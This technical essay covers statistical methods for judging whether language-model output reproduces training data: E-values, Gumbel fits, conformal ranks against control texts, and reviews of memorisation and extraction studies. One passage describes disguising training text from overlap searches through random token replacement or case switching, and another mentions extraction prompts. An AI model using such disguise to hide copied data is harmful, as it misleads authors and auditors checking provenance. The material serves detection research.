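A passage can be almost certain to appear in one context and very rare everywhere else. Wuhrmann, Kucherenko and Kucharavy (2025), in *Low-Perplexity LLM-Generated Sequences and Where To Find Them*, show how large the difference can be. They prompted Pythia, an open language model trained on the Pile (a public corpus of about 300 billion tokens), with extracts of 20 to 40 tokens from Wikipedia articles on genetics, nuclear physics, drugs and cryptography. They then collected every run of six tokens in which the model had given each token a probability of at least 0.9.

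Only 1,909 of the 4,701 confident runs, or 41 per cent, occurred anywhere in the Pile. The proportion ranged from 25 per cent for nuclear physics to 67 per cent for drugs, on which the Pile includes a lot of medical literature. The true proportions may be somewhat higher, because Pythia and the search index split text into tokens differently, which can hide a match. About a fifth of the runs repeated part of the prompt, which may explain why the model was so confident about some runs that appear nowhere in the Pile.

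Six tokens that each have a probability of at least 0.9 have a joint probability of at least 0.53. If the investigator used that figure as the probability of finding the run at a given place in the corpus, the expected number of occurrences in the Pile would be more than 150 billion. The actual number was often zero. An E-value requires P(x) to be the probability of the passage at a random place in the corpus, not its probability given the preceding text in the answer.

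In *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026) estimate a probability of this kind. Researchers often say that a model has memorised a training sequence if it gives the ending s a high probability after the opening p. Tiwari and colleagues object that some endings are likely after almost anything. For example, a model may complete "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe" because the name is a common placeholder, even if that exact sentence is in the training data.

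They therefore require a sequence to meet two conditions:

P(s | p) > m and P(s | p) / P(s) > n

Here m and n are thresholds, not text lengths. P(s) is the average probability of the ending after openings drawn at random from the training data. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the second condition equals P(p | s) / P(p), so it also measures how much more likely the opening becomes given the ending.

Tiwari and colleagues tested the method on two families of open models, OPT and Llama. They averaged over 5,000 random openings for each ending and repeated the calculation five times. For the largest models, 55 to 90 per cent of the sequences that met the first condition failed the second, although the conventional definition would have labelled them as memorised. The highest figure was for four-token names, many of them those of politicians, celebrities and countries. In a separate test on 50-token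 endings from sequences that occur only once in the Pile, about 40 per cent of those that met the first condition failed the second.

These percentages depend heavily on the thresholds. Tiwari and colleagues set n to the average ratio for a handful of stock phrases and paragraphs, such as "Thank you for your time and consideration", and they note that this does not guarantee a particular false-positive rate. The result for names is convincing because four tokens carry little information under any reasonable model. The result for long endings is harder to interpret because a sequence that occurs once in 300 billion tokens is not common in the usual sense. Its ending may have near-copies elsewhere or may be easy to predict.

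The estimate of P(s) is also too rough for an E-value. Suppose one opening in a million gives an ending a probability of 0.5, while the others give it practically none. The true average is 5 × 10^(−7), but a sample of 5,000 openings will almost always contain no such opening, so the estimate will be far too low. An ending that is ordinary within its own subject will then look memorised. An investigator could instead draw the openings from documents on the same subject. This would test whether another writer on that subject might have produced the same words, which is usually the more realistic alternative to copying.

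### When the reference model has seen the passage

A reference model trained on the suspected source may give a copied passage a high probability because it has memorised the passage too. The investigator would then wrongly conclude that the words were easy to predict.

Cooper and colleagues' measurements show how large this error can be. They calculated the probability that Llama 3.1 70B gives to each 50-token passage of several books, given the 50 tokens before it. After they removed quotations from older works, the most predictable passage in each book published after the model's training had a probability between 10^(−27) and 10^(−21), or 1.4 to 1.8 bits per token. Even a passage with a probability of 10^(−21) would have an E-value of only 0.000005 in the search of five trillion tokens.

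Llama 3.1 70B was trained on *The Da Vinci Code*. About 12 per cent of the book's text lies in 50-token passages that the model has at least a 95 per cent chance of reproducing exactly within 100,000 attempts. Each of these passages must have a probability of at least 3 × 10^(−5), which is at most about 15 bits in total, or 0.3 bits per token. If an answer copied one of them and the investigator used the same model as the reference model, the E-value would be at least about 150 billion, and the copied passage would be classed as ordinary English.

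Tiwari and colleagues use the model under investigation as its own reference model, which can hide memorisation. Training on a passage may make its ending more likely after unrelated openings as well as after its own, which lowers the ratio. They suggest that this is why their scores level off for the most strongly memorised sequences in a small experiment, in which they retrained a model without each of 50 sequences in turn. The correlation between their score and the effect of removing the sequence was 0.71.

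Their examples of passages with common endings include a scene in which a woman named Emma tells a ship's purser that she can read and write, and he hands her a form. Its score of 1.48 means, by their definition, that the ending was only about one and a half times as likely after its own opening as after random ones. No unrelated author would write that scene in the same words. Either the model had learned the ending well enough to produce it after almost any opening, or the ratio is a poor measure of how common a long passage is.

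The same behaviour is useful for quotations. A reference model that has learned "The Raven" gives Poe's lines a high probability, so an answer that quotes them does not appear to have copied from a recent novel that also quotes them. The investigator needs a reference model that has learned what many writers have in common but was not trained on the particular source in question.

One way to get such a model is to train it only on documents older than the source. Another is to divide the corpus in two, train a model on each half, and score every passage with the model that was not trained on the document it came from. This fails if the other half contains copies of the document, so the investigator has to remove duplicates first. For a bestseller, that means finding every review, fan site and pirated copy that reproduces part of the text, while keeping any document whose author arrived at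 the same words independently. It is usually clear whether a 200-token passage was copied, but the investigator cannot tell from the words alone whether a six-token phrase was.

A reference model can also make the opposite error. A small model trained on newspapers would give software licences too low a probability. The bound on the E-value would then fail, and the investigator might accuse a developer of copying standard legal wording. A model that has memorised the source errs in the safer direction, because too high a probability makes the E-value too large. A match that is significant even under a capable reference model that may have been trained on the suspected source is therefore especially strong evidence against coincidence, but the investigator learns very little if the match is not significant under such a model.

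## Calibrating on real text that cannot have been copied

An investigator can measure how high scores go without copying, instead of assuming a chance model. They search the corpus for matches to control texts that have no connection with it, record the best score for each control, and count how many score at least as high as the suspicious match. If the controls resemble the suspicious text in length, subject and style, their scores already reflect set phrases and templates, so the investigator doesn't have to model these separately.

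### Unrelated sequences as controls

No theorem gives lambda and K for alignments with gaps, so biologists measured chance scores instead. *Empirical Statistical Estimates for Sequence Similarity Searches* (Pearson, 1998) takes these measurements from the search itself. A search program compares a protein with tens of thousands of others, and even the largest protein families make up less than 5 per cent of a comprehensive database, so almost every score comes from an unrelated sequence. These scores show how high chance matches score for that query, scoring scheme and database.

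Long sequences score higher by chance than short ones, so Pearson first removes the effect of length. The program groups the database sequences by length and fits a line to the average scores of the groups:

average score = r ln n + c

Here n is the length of the database sequence, and r and c are constants. The program then calculates z, the number of standard deviations by which each score exceeds the line. The Gumbel distribution gives the probability that an unrelated sequence scores at least as high:

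P = 1 − exp(−e^(−1.28z − 0.58))

Multiplying the P-value by the number of sequences in the database gives the E-value. For example, Pearson searched 58,741 proteins for relatives of a mouse enzyme. The highest-scoring unrelated protein, from yeast, was 8.6 standard deviations above the line. The Gumbel formula gives a P-value of about 9 in a million, so the E-value is 0.53. The best chance match in a search should have an E-value of about one, so the yeast protein's score is unremarkable.

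If the query's real relatives stayed in the sample, their high scores would make chance scores look more variable than they are, and every match would look less significant. Pearson's program therefore discards scores more than five standard deviations above the line and refits the line. In searches with 110 proteins, this step removed an average of 109 scores out of about 59,000. Some of them probably came from unrelated proteins, since about 54 of 59,000 chance scores would exceed that limit under the Gumbel distribution. Losing these chance scores has little effect on the fit.

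Pearson checked the E-values with proteins from 54 families. If the estimates are accurate, the best unrelated match should have a P-value below 0.02 in about 2 per cent of searches, below 0.1 in about 10 per cent, and so on. The results followed this pattern closely, and the estimates rarely overstated the significance of a match by more than a factor of two.

Pearson had left out proteins dominated by a few amino acids, such as keratins and histones, because they produce apparently significant matches with unrelated proteins. Low gap penalties also made the fit worse. In the search with the mouse enzyme, they raised the E-value of the best unrelated match from 0.53 to 81. In a DNA search they lowered it from 0.21 to 0.025, so an unrelated sequence appeared significant. Pearson advises repeating the accuracy check before trusting the estimates for an unusual scoring scheme or database, and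 a corpus of web pages would certainly be unusual.

In the opening case, an investigator could align the answer with a random sample of 60,000 training documents, fit the curve, and multiply P by the 3.2 billion documents in the corpus. If the answer is full of stock phrases, the sampled documents will score higher too, and the fitted curve will allow for this.

Discarding high scores is riskier with text than with proteins. An extreme score between two proteins usually means that they share an ancestor, which is what the biologist wants to find, but one between two texts may come from a licence, a Bible verse or a form letter. If the investigator discards these matches, the curve will not account for them, and a match on another licence will look like evidence of copying.

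The sample is also small compared with the corpus. An E-value of 0.01 in 3.2 billion documents requires a P-value of about 3 × 10^(−12), but the highest score in a sample of 60,000 has a P-value of roughly 2 × 10^(−5). The investigator would have to trust the curve at probabilities millions of times smaller than any they could check with the sample.

### A Gumbel curve for books

*GNAT* (Pial and Skiena, 2023) applied this approach to prose. The tool uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, but it can align whole sentences, paragraphs or chapters instead of tokens. It compares paragraphs with SBERT, a language model that converts passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. This lets it match paragraphs from two translations of a novel, even though the translations may share few phrases.

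Pial and Skiena first measured the similarity of 100 million random pairs of paragraphs. They gave a pair a positive score only if its similarity was more than three standard deviations above the average for random pairs. If similarities follow a bell curve, about one random pair in 740 is that similar. The average score for unrelated paragraphs is therefore negative, as the Karlin-Altschul theorem requires.

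They then took 1,000 unrelated books by different authors and aligned every book with every other. Of the 499,500 possible pairs, about 250,000 produced an alignment. The best scores from these pairs closely followed a Gumbel distribution with a location (its peak) of 1.29 and a scale of 0.30. The scale is 1/λ, so lambda is about 3.3, and a chance match becomes ten times rarer with every 0.69 points of score. The probability that two unrelated books have a best score of at least x is

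P = 1 − exp(−e^(−(x − 1.29)/0.30))

For a score of 5, P is about 4 in a million, so someone who compared a book with a million unrelated books should expect about four scores that high by chance. An E-value of 0.01 in the same search would require a score of about 6.8.

The true number of chance matches is probably closer to two than four, because Pial and Skiena's curve leaves out the pairs with no alignment, about half of the total. They also used the average book length for every pair. Under the Karlin-Altschul formula, two books that are each twice the average length have four times as many places for a match, so the P-value should be about four times as large. The 250,000 pairs are also not independent. They were drawn from 1,000 books, each of which appears in about 500 pairs, so a few unusual books could influence the fit.

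Pial and Skiena used the curve to calculate P-values for several pairs of books, including these:

| Books compared | Best score | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| *Captain Hatteras* and another translation of its first part | 42.96 | 2 × 10^(−60) |
| Two volumes of the *Decameron*, same translator | 16.40 | 2 × 10^(−22) |
| Two parts of *Captain Hatteras*, possibly different translators | 2.87 | 0.005 |
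| A volume of the *Decameron* and the first part of *Captain Hatteras* | 1.92 | 0.12 |

The smallest of these P-values depend entirely on extrapolation, because the highest score among 250,000 chance pairs should be about 5, whereas the two translations scored 43. If the scale were 0.33 instead of 0.30, the translations' P-value would be about 300,000 times larger. That would not matter, because they are obviously related. But the same change would make the E-value of a borderline match with a score of 6.8 about five times larger.

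The two volumes of the *Decameron* contain different tales, so their tiny P-value is not evidence that one copied from the other. The null hypothesis was that the books are unrelated, but these two share an author, a translator and a frame story. Likewise, a model's answer in a novelist's style could be significantly similar to the novels without repeating a sentence from them.

Matching by meaning also works less well when the wording matters. Pial and Skiena compared their tool with the three best entries in the original competition on a standard plagiarism test. The F1 score they used combines the proportion of plagiarism found with the proportion of detections that are correct. With SBERT, the tool scored 0.85 on summaries of a source, compared with 0.35 to 0.61 for the competitors. On copies that a program had randomly altered, it scored only 0.58, while the competitors scored 0.74 to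 0.82.

Pial and Skiena leave open how well their statistical method works for alignments of words or sentences. Dębowski's results are a reason for caution, because the longest repeats in real texts grew faster than the logarithm of text length, which is the growth rate that a Gumbel curve with a fixed scale implies.

### Ranking a passage against controls

An investigator can avoid fitting a curve altogether by ranking the suspicious passage among the controls. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues score a suspected training passage and N control passages that the model has not seen. If c of the controls score at least as high as the suspected passage, its conformal P-value is

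P = (1 + c) / (N + 1)

If the suspected passage is just another passage that the model never saw, it is equally likely to take any of the N + 1 places in the ranking, so it comes first with probability 1/(N + 1) and in the top five with probability 5/(N + 1). In a tie, the suspected passage takes the lower place, which can only make the test stricter. The argument holds for any distribution of scores, so Cooper and colleagues do not need to assume a Gumbel curve or independent tokens. But their controls must resemble the suspected passage in everything that affects the score, except whether it was in the training data.

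With N controls, the P-value cannot be lower than 1/(N + 1), or about 0.0002 for 5,000 controls. A passage that narrowly beats the best control therefore gets the same P-value as one that scores far higher.

The stated error rate is an average over all the sets of controls the researchers might have drawn. If a passage must score higher than the fifth-highest of 5,000 controls, the average false-positive rate is 0.1 per cent. For a particular set of controls, the true rate will usually be between about 0.03 and 0.2 per cent.

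Cooper and colleagues calculate the probability that a model, given the opening of a passage, will produce its exact ending. This probability differs from the score of an alignment found by searching a corpus. Calculating it requires the model's own probabilities, which a user of a commercial chatbot may not be able to see.

The researchers tested OLMo 2 32B, a model with public training data, on Wikipedia. The suspected passages were 5,000 extracts from entries dated between January 2021 and December 2023, when the training data ends. The controls were 5,000 extracts from entries dated 2024. For each extract, they gave the model 50 tokens and had it choose the most probable next token at every step. They then checked whether the continuation exactly matched the next 10 or 50 tokens of the original text.

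The model reproduced the 10-token endings of 7.54 per cent of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test would flag passages outside the training data, was 1.84 per cent. Predictable wording could therefore account for about 24 per cent of the apparent memorisation. The model reproduced the 50-token endings of 0.74 per cent of the training passages, against a floor of 0.04 per cent. That floor was too high, because it came from a single control passage that contained text from before the cut-off.

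Exact matching records only whether the model reproduced an ending, so Cooper and colleagues also ranked passages by the probability of the ending when the model samples from the 40 most likely tokens at each step. To keep the false-positive rate at 0.1 per cent, they had to set the probability threshold for 10-token endings at 0.95, because the model assigned probabilities close to 1 to some endings that were not in its training data. The threshold for 50-token endings was only about 9 in a million. After subtracting the false-positive rate, 1.06 per cent of training passages passed with the shorter endings and 2.64 per cent with the longer ones. The shorter endings therefore provided less evidence of memorisation, even though they had produced ten times as many exact matches.

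A few contaminated controls can greatly change the estimate at such strict thresholds. Cooper and colleagues found that 12 of the 5,000 controls contained text from before the cut-off, and ten of these were among the highest-scoring. At the strictest level, a training passage must score higher than every control. Removing the 12 raised the estimated memorisation rate at that level from 0.44 to 3.06 per cent.

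Contaminated controls cause memorised passages to be missed, but poorly matched controls can produce false positives. For example, Wikipedia entries from 2024 may describe people and events absent from the model's training data, which could make them harder to predict than older entries. The threshold would then be too low. Cooper and colleagues acknowledge that some mismatch can remain however carefully researchers choose the controls.

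Controls can also show that a test is faulty. When the researchers tried the "repeat after me" prompt on a version of OLMo 2 32B, it succeeded with 70.1 per cent of training passages and 70.6 per cent of unseen ones. They also examined a method that involves searching for an unusual prompt that makes a model produce a given sentence. If the prompt is shorter than the sentence, the sentence is counted as memorised. With a slightly relaxed version of this method, Llama 2 13B produced a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, but it also produced a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model was trained.

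### Controls for a single book

Wikipedia has many comparable passages, but an author usually wants to know about one particular book. Cooper and colleagues paired four books in Llama 3.1's training data with books that the same authors published after the training cut-off. The threshold for the earlier book was the highest score of any 50-token passage in the later one, rounded up to the next power of ten. The results for the 70B model were:

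| Book in the training data | Control book | Threshold | Share of text above threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Da Vinci Code* | *The Secret of Secrets* | 10^(−21) | 68.5% |
| *The Hunger Games* | *Sunrise on the Reaping* | 10^(−27) | 53.3% |
| *We Were Eight Years in Power* | *The Message* | 10^(−24) | 31.3% |
| *Killer Instinct* | *The Oligarch's Daughter* | 10^(−24) | One passage |

These thresholds have no known false-positive rate. Neighbouring passages share most of their words, so 100,000 overlapping passages from one book are not 100,000 separate controls. Each threshold is the highest score in one other book, and a different control book might have given a different figure. But most of the result does not depend on the exact threshold. When Cooper and colleagues raised each threshold by a factor of 100,000, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* above it fell only to 55.6 per cent, and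 that of *The Hunger Games* to 46.4 per cent.

To find quotations to remove from the control books, Cooper and colleagues examined the highest-scoring passages and used the language model Claude to search the web for earlier sources. They removed each passage only after a person had verified its source. In *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the quotations included lines from *The Hunger Games*.

Pearson's program removes a protein because its score is high, whereas Cooper and colleagues removed a passage only when they had evidence that it came from somewhere else. Their approach is slower, but it keeps predictable passages that the author wrote independently. But they did not remove quotations from the books in the training data, so the model may have learned some of the text above the threshold from other sources.

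### Ranks and fitted curves

The ranking method also works with alignment scores. An investigator could take 999 control texts written after the corpus was assembled, cut each to the length of the model's answer, and align each one with the whole corpus. If the answer's best match scores higher than the best match of every control, the P-value is 0.001. The investigator does not need to correct for corpus size, because the controls were searched against the same corpus as the answer.

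Calibrating on real text can give a very different result from the random-token model. Under that model, 20-token matches were virtually impossible for the 1,000 outside sentences that Barmina and colleagues tested, but eight of the sentences had one. Another sentence of the same kind with a 20-token match would therefore have a conformal P-value of 9/1,001, or about 0.009. Even that may be too low, because the sample left out sentences that occurred whole in the corpus, which would have been some of the highest-scoring controls.

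An investigator who tests many answers still has to correct for the number of tests, and the floor on the P-value makes this difficult. Testing 10,000 answers with at most a 1 per cent chance of any false positive requires a P-value of one in a million for each answer, and therefore about a million controls. Cooper and colleagues calculate that they would need about five million controls to keep this chance to 0.1 per cent for their 5,000 Wikipedia passages. With the 5,000 controls they had, they could have tested only five passages at that standard.

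Controlling the false discovery rate requires far fewer controls. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure sorts the P-values of J passages from lowest to highest and finds the largest r for which the r-th P-value is at most rδ/J, where δ is the acceptable proportion of false discoveries. It then accepts the first r passages. Suppose 100 of 5,000 passages beat every one of 5,000 controls, and δ is 5 per cent. Each of the 100 has a P-value of 0.0002, below the limit of 100 × 0.05/5,000, or 0.001, so the procedure accepts them all. Cooper and colleagues note that the guarantee requires that no scores tie or that ties be broken at random.

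A fitted curve can give arbitrarily small P-values because it assumes that the tail keeps the same shape beyond the observed scores. Pial and Skiena's 250,000 pairs could not give a conformal P-value below about 4 in a million, but their curve gave one of 2 × 10^(−60). That value is reliable only if the assumption is correct, which the observed scores cannot confirm.

Ranks can test the curve over the range they cover. An investigator could fit the curve to one set of controls and use it to calculate P-values for another 10,000. About 100 of these P-values should be below 0.01, and about ten below 0.001. If 60 are below 0.001, the curve underestimates how often high scores occur by chance, and its predictions for even higher scores are probably worse.

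### Human writing as a baseline

Human writing is the obvious source of controls for a model's answer. Researchers often compare texts by their n-gram novelty, the proportion of runs of n tokens that do not occur in the training data. *Death of the Novel(ty)* reports in its 2025 survey of earlier work that GPT-2 tended to copy large chunks of its training data. It also cites a 2024 finding by Chakrabarty and colleagues that text from language models is less novel than human writing.

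Such a difference can arise without copying, because a model that tends to produce common phrases will share more short runs with any large corpus than a writer with an unusual style. The comparison is more informative for long runs, which common phrases alone rarely produce.

Low-quality text can also look original. *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG* (2024) gives the example of a model writing "n-gram n-gram n-gram n-gram", which counts as novel because it does not occur in Dolma, a large public training corpus. In *Death of the Novel(ty)*, experts closely read human and model-generated passages, and highly novel wording in the models' text often made less sense in context. A model that writes partly incoherent text may therefore match the corpus less often than a competent human writer, even if it also copies some passages.

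Paraphrase causes a similar problem. *LLM generation novelty through the lens of semantic similarity* (2025) points out that measures based on shared wording may treat a reworded passage as new, and proposes comparing meanings instead. An alignment score can still detect near-verbatim copying without counting every text on the same subject as a match.

An average over a whole answer is also a poor way to find one copied passage. A 1,000-token answer contains 991 runs of ten tokens. An exact copy of a 30-token passage accounts for 21 of them and lowers the answer's novelty by about two percentage points. If the 11th and 21st tokens of the passage differ, as in the opening case, only one ten-token run still matches, and novelty falls by 0.1 points. Comparing the best alignment score in the answer with the best scores in human texts would make the same passage much easier to detect.

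The choice of human texts determines what the comparison can show. People quote, reuse templates and sometimes plagiarise. If the investigator leaves this material in the controls, the null hypothesis is that the model's answer overlaps with the corpus no more than human writing does, so a model that quotes the Bible as often as people do would pass. If the investigator removes quotations from the controls, they must also remove them from the answer, or every quotation will look suspicious.

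The human texts should also be absent from the corpus but similar to the answer in subject and form. An encyclopaedia-style answer about photosynthesis will share more phrases with the web than a news report about an event last week, whether people or models wrote them. Some of the text on recent web pages may also come from language models. If those models copied from the same corpus, the supposedly human baseline will be too high.

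### Searches of generated sequences

The following text studies supply most of the parts for a Karlin-Altschul test of language-model output, but none reports a Karlin-Altschul E-value for such output. Pial and Skiena compared books, and Vesanto and colleagues searched newspapers. OLMoTrace searches training data for matches to a model's answers but only ranks them. Cooper and colleagues did not search for alignments.

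Researchers who generate proteins with AI have search tools that calculate E-values, but they too have used other measures to judge memorisation. *Navigating heterogeneous protein landscapes through geometry-aware smoothing* (2026) uses BLAST to compare generated antibodies with the training set. An antibody has two kinds of protein chain, heavy and light. The researchers found the closest training match for each chain and recorded the lower of the two percentages of identical amino acids. They treated 70 to 90 per cent as novel but plausible, and more than 95 per cent as a sign of possible memorisation. For one generation method, 65.8 per cent of the antibodies exceeded 95 per cent, although its output had scored highly on measures of quality.

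An E-value would be less useful for this purpose, because antibodies share so much of their structure that even a new one is likely to have a highly significant match in the training set. The percentage of identical amino acids can distinguish a near-copy from an antibody that is merely related. Contracts and software licences have the same problem, because two documents drafted independently may be far too similar for chance to explain, even though neither was copied from the other.

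*ProteinZero* (2025) uses an E-value only as a loose filter. The researchers searched a protein database for relatives of their generated proteins and accepted matches with E-values of up to 10, to miss as few as possible. They then sorted the proteins by their percentage of identical amino acids and compared the results with those from the original model. Further training had not significantly increased the proportion with more than 70 per cent identity. The original model served as the control, so the researchers could look for a change in copying without calculating how much similarity to expect by chance.

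## What a significant match says about memorisation

Suppose the investigator in the opening case calibrates the search on real text and still gets an E-value of one in a billion. Coincidence is no longer a serious explanation for the 30-token match, but four others remain. The model may have memorised the passage from the document the search found, or learned it from another copy or a quotation. It may have predicted the words from similar text without having seen the passage. Or it may have copied them from its prompt or from a web page it read while answering.

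An E-value depends only on the answer, the corpus and the chance model, so the same answer gets the same E-value whether the language model memorised the words or copied them from the prompt. The E-value can help identify prediction if the investigator scores the passage with a reference model.

| Explanation | E-value | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| The model memorised this document | Small | Retraining the model without the document |
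| It learned the words from another copy | Small | Searching for other copies and near-copies |
| It predicted the words | Small for random tokens, larger with a good reference model | Prompting a model that has not seen them |
| It copied the words from its prompt | Small | Comparing the answer with the prompt |

### Words supplied by the prompt

The investigator can detect simple copying from the prompt by aligning the answer with the prompt as well as with the corpus. Scattered hints are harder to detect. Cooper and colleagues give an example from the method that searches for a short, unusual prompt to produce a given sentence. One published prompt for "To be or not to be, that is the question" was "urgesTOBE quote!", which contains the first two words.

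A larger dispute concerns *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, the 2026 study that measured how much of a book was covered by short matches. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1, then asked each model to write passages of copyrighted books from detailed summaries, generating 100 outputs per passage. A word of the book counted as covered if it lay in a run of at least five words that the book shared with any output. Coverage reached 85 to 90 per cent for some books.

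In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, A. Feder Cooper objects that the summaries may have supplied many of the matching words. Cooper invents a book that contains "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and their decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could write the eight-word phrase from the summary alone. The researchers removed any five-word run that also appeared in the prompt, but that would not remove this phrase, which shares no five-word run with the summary.

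If two random words agree one time in a hundred, the expected number of eight-word matches by chance between a 300-word output and a 100,000-word book is about three in a billion. The match is therefore highly significant even though the summary explains it, so an E-value would not reveal the problem.

The study's comparisons only partly answer the objection. In one, the researchers compared outputs with a different book from the one summarised, so the result could not show how much a summary of the right book reveals. In another, they trained GPT-4o further on synthetic stories instead of real books, and its outputs still covered 19.4 per cent of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Cooper argues that the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' original training.

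The objection applies mainly to the coverage figures. For 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20 and 51 per cent even though no single output shared a run of more than 20 words with its excerpt. Elsewhere in the study, the runs were much longer, up to about 460 words. Cooper accepts that a model could not assemble a run of even 200 words from a summary.

### Deleting a passage and retraining

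The most direct test of whether a model learned a passage from a particular document is to retrain the model without that document. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu and colleagues did this for many thousands of passages at once. They trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web pages, then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25 exactly. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 documents.

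Liu and colleagues deleted these 50-token sequences from the training data and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40 per cent of them word for word. When the researchers also deleted every stretch of text that shared five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the proportion fell to about 1 per cent.

One surviving sequence was the opening of the second paragraph of the US Declaration of Independence, with "(and women)" inserted after "all men". Deleting this version left the ordinary wording in the training data, and the new model could learn the rest of the sentence from that. Liu and colleagues checked a random sample of surviving sequences and found near-copies of every one. Under the strictest filter, the survivors were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. The researchers found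 no case of a model composing the missing text creatively.

Cooper and colleagues reply that a near-copy of a training passage is effectively training data, so completing it is evidence of memorisation. They also argue that the failure of one test does not make all extraction evidence unreliable. Their reply explains most of the 40 per cent, and Liu and colleagues' own search for near-copies supports it. The reply is less convincing for the last 1 per cent, because the five-token filter would have removed most near-copies. The completions were also only 25 tokens long, half the length researchers usually require as evidence of memorisation.

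The experiment matters more for identifying a source than for detecting memorisation. A search of the original corpus would find a highly significant match between the new model's output and the deleted page, even though the new model was not trained on that page. An author who finds such a match can conclude that the model learned the words from somewhere, but not that it learned them from the author's website.

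A matching passage may not be the source of the model's output, even if it occurs only once in the training data. Stanford AI Lab prompted Pythia with part of a list of medical abbreviations, and it continued with "serum glutamic oxaloacetic transaminase" and the next entries. The exact sequence occurs once in the training data. But a version of the model saved before training reached that sequence produced the same words, presumably because it had learned the abbreviations and their expansions from other medical texts. Under a random-token model, the match would look extremely significant because the words are so rare.

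Saved versions also allow an experiment that takes less compute than retraining from scratch. The Stanford researchers made two copies of a partly trained model and continued training both on nearly identical data, inserting a chosen passage at regular intervals into the data for only one. Any difference in how well the two models reproduce the passage is due to the insertions. The models needed to see a passage repeatedly before they could reproduce it.

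A model can also combine memorisation and prediction within one sentence. Many models complete the first sentence of *Harry Potter and the Philosopher's Stone* with "thank you very much". When the Stanford researchers altered a model's internal state at different points in the sentence, they found that "thank" depended on the mention of Mr and Mrs Dursley, but "much" depended only on "thank" and "very". The model had apparently memorised how the phrase begins, then completed it as any model of English would.

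### Training data disguised from a search

Liu and colleagues also showed that someone could hide a text from a search for shared runs and still teach it to a model. They took recent texts of about 250 tokens and trained existing models on up to 2,000 altered versions of each. In one method, they replaced about half of the tokens with random ones, at different positions in each version. No version contained a long run of the original, but even a model with 0.5 billion parameters learned to reproduce the text by combining the versions.

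A scored alignment could detect this disguise. If random tokens agree one time in a hundred, a scoring scheme designed for copies with half their tokens changed averages 2.3 bits per position, or about 580 bits for a 250-token text. That is far more than the roughly 59 bits needed for an E-value of 0.01 in the opening case. The +1/−1 scheme would miss it because agreements and differences would cancel.

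Another method was to switch letters between upper and lower case at random. This changes how the tokenizer divides the text, so the altered text may share almost no tokens with the original. The investigator could find the match by converting both texts to lower case before searching.

### Related proteins

Biologists usually take a small E-value between two proteins as evidence of a common ancestor, not as evidence that one is a copy of the other. Suppose a model generates a protein of 300 letters, half of which match a protein in its training data. Two random amino acids are the same about 6 per cent of the time. With scores designed for 50 per cent identity, the match carries about 322 bits, so its E-value in a database of ten billion letters is about 3 × 10^(−85). But 150 letters differ, so the generated protein is not a near-verbatim copy.

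As with the generated antibodies, a significant match shows only that the protein is related to proteins in the training data. To look for copying, researchers could withhold some natural members of the family from training and measure how closely each resembles its nearest relative in the training data. If the generated proteins are consistently closer to the training data than the withheld ones are, the model may be copying.

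### Where the length cut-offs come from

Most researchers who study memorisation use a length threshold instead of E-values. They usually count an output as memorised if it shares a run of at least 50 tokens (about 37 words) with the training data.

One early source for the 50-token threshold is *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (Lee, Ippolito and colleagues, 2021). The researchers needed to decide how long a repeated passage had to be before they deleted it from training data. Matches shorter than 10 tokens were very common. The researchers inspected matches of 25 tokens, found no false positives, and doubled the length to leave a wide margin for error.

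Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, reached the same number in a similar way. They measured overlap in news articles written after RedPajama, the largest training dataset in their comparison, was created. Apart from direct quotations, they found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, and they too doubled this length. They also excluded output with little variety, such as lists of numbers.

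Other studies use different minimum match lengths. *LLMs and Memorization* (2024) requires more than 160 characters, or about 40 tokens, partly because Nasr and colleagues had found no chance matches longer than about 100 characters. The researchers first checked that their books contained no licences or standard headers. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) uses 32 tokens to study when Pythia memorises text. After 10,000 training steps, the model already produced more than 80 per cent of the text it would later memorise, almost double the proportion for control sequences. A strict 32-token test misses much of this early learning because one wrong token makes it fail.

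None of these minimums comes from a stated error rate. Finding no false positives in a sample gives only an upper limit on how common they are, and that limit depends on the sample size. If someone checks 100 matches and finds none, the true proportion could still be as high as 3 per cent. Doubling the length makes false positives rarer, but how much rarer depends on how many bits each extra token carries.

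The table shows the number of bits per token at which an unbroken match of the minimum length would have an E-value of 0.01 in the opening case, assuming that four tokens make about three words.

| Minimum length | Approximate tokens | Bits needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| 5 words | 7 | 8.9 |
| 20 words | 27 | 2.2 |
| 32 tokens | 32 | 1.8 |
| 160 characters | 40 | 1.5 |
| 50 tokens | 50 | 1.2 |
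| 100 words | 133 | 0.4 |

The 50-token minimum is reasonable for original prose, since even the most predictable passages in Cooper and colleagues' control set of recent novels and non-fiction carried at least 1.4 bits per token. The minimum fails for a licence with half a bit per token, so a study that uses it also has to remove formulaic text. Some other text also comes close to the minimum. One of the outside sentences that Barmina and colleagues tested shared a run of 49 tokens with OLMo 3's training data.

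The margin is smaller in a larger search. Nasr and colleagues generated a billion tokens from each of nine open models. Compared with a corpus the size of the Pile (about 300 billion tokens), that output would produce about 270,000 chance matches of 50 tokens if each token carried one bit of information, but only about 0.008 if each carried 1.5 bits. They found about 365,000 different 50-token matches for GPT-Neo 1.3B, the smallest model. These matches are strong evidence of memorisation if the text is ordinary prose, but much weaker evidence if most of it is boilerplate.

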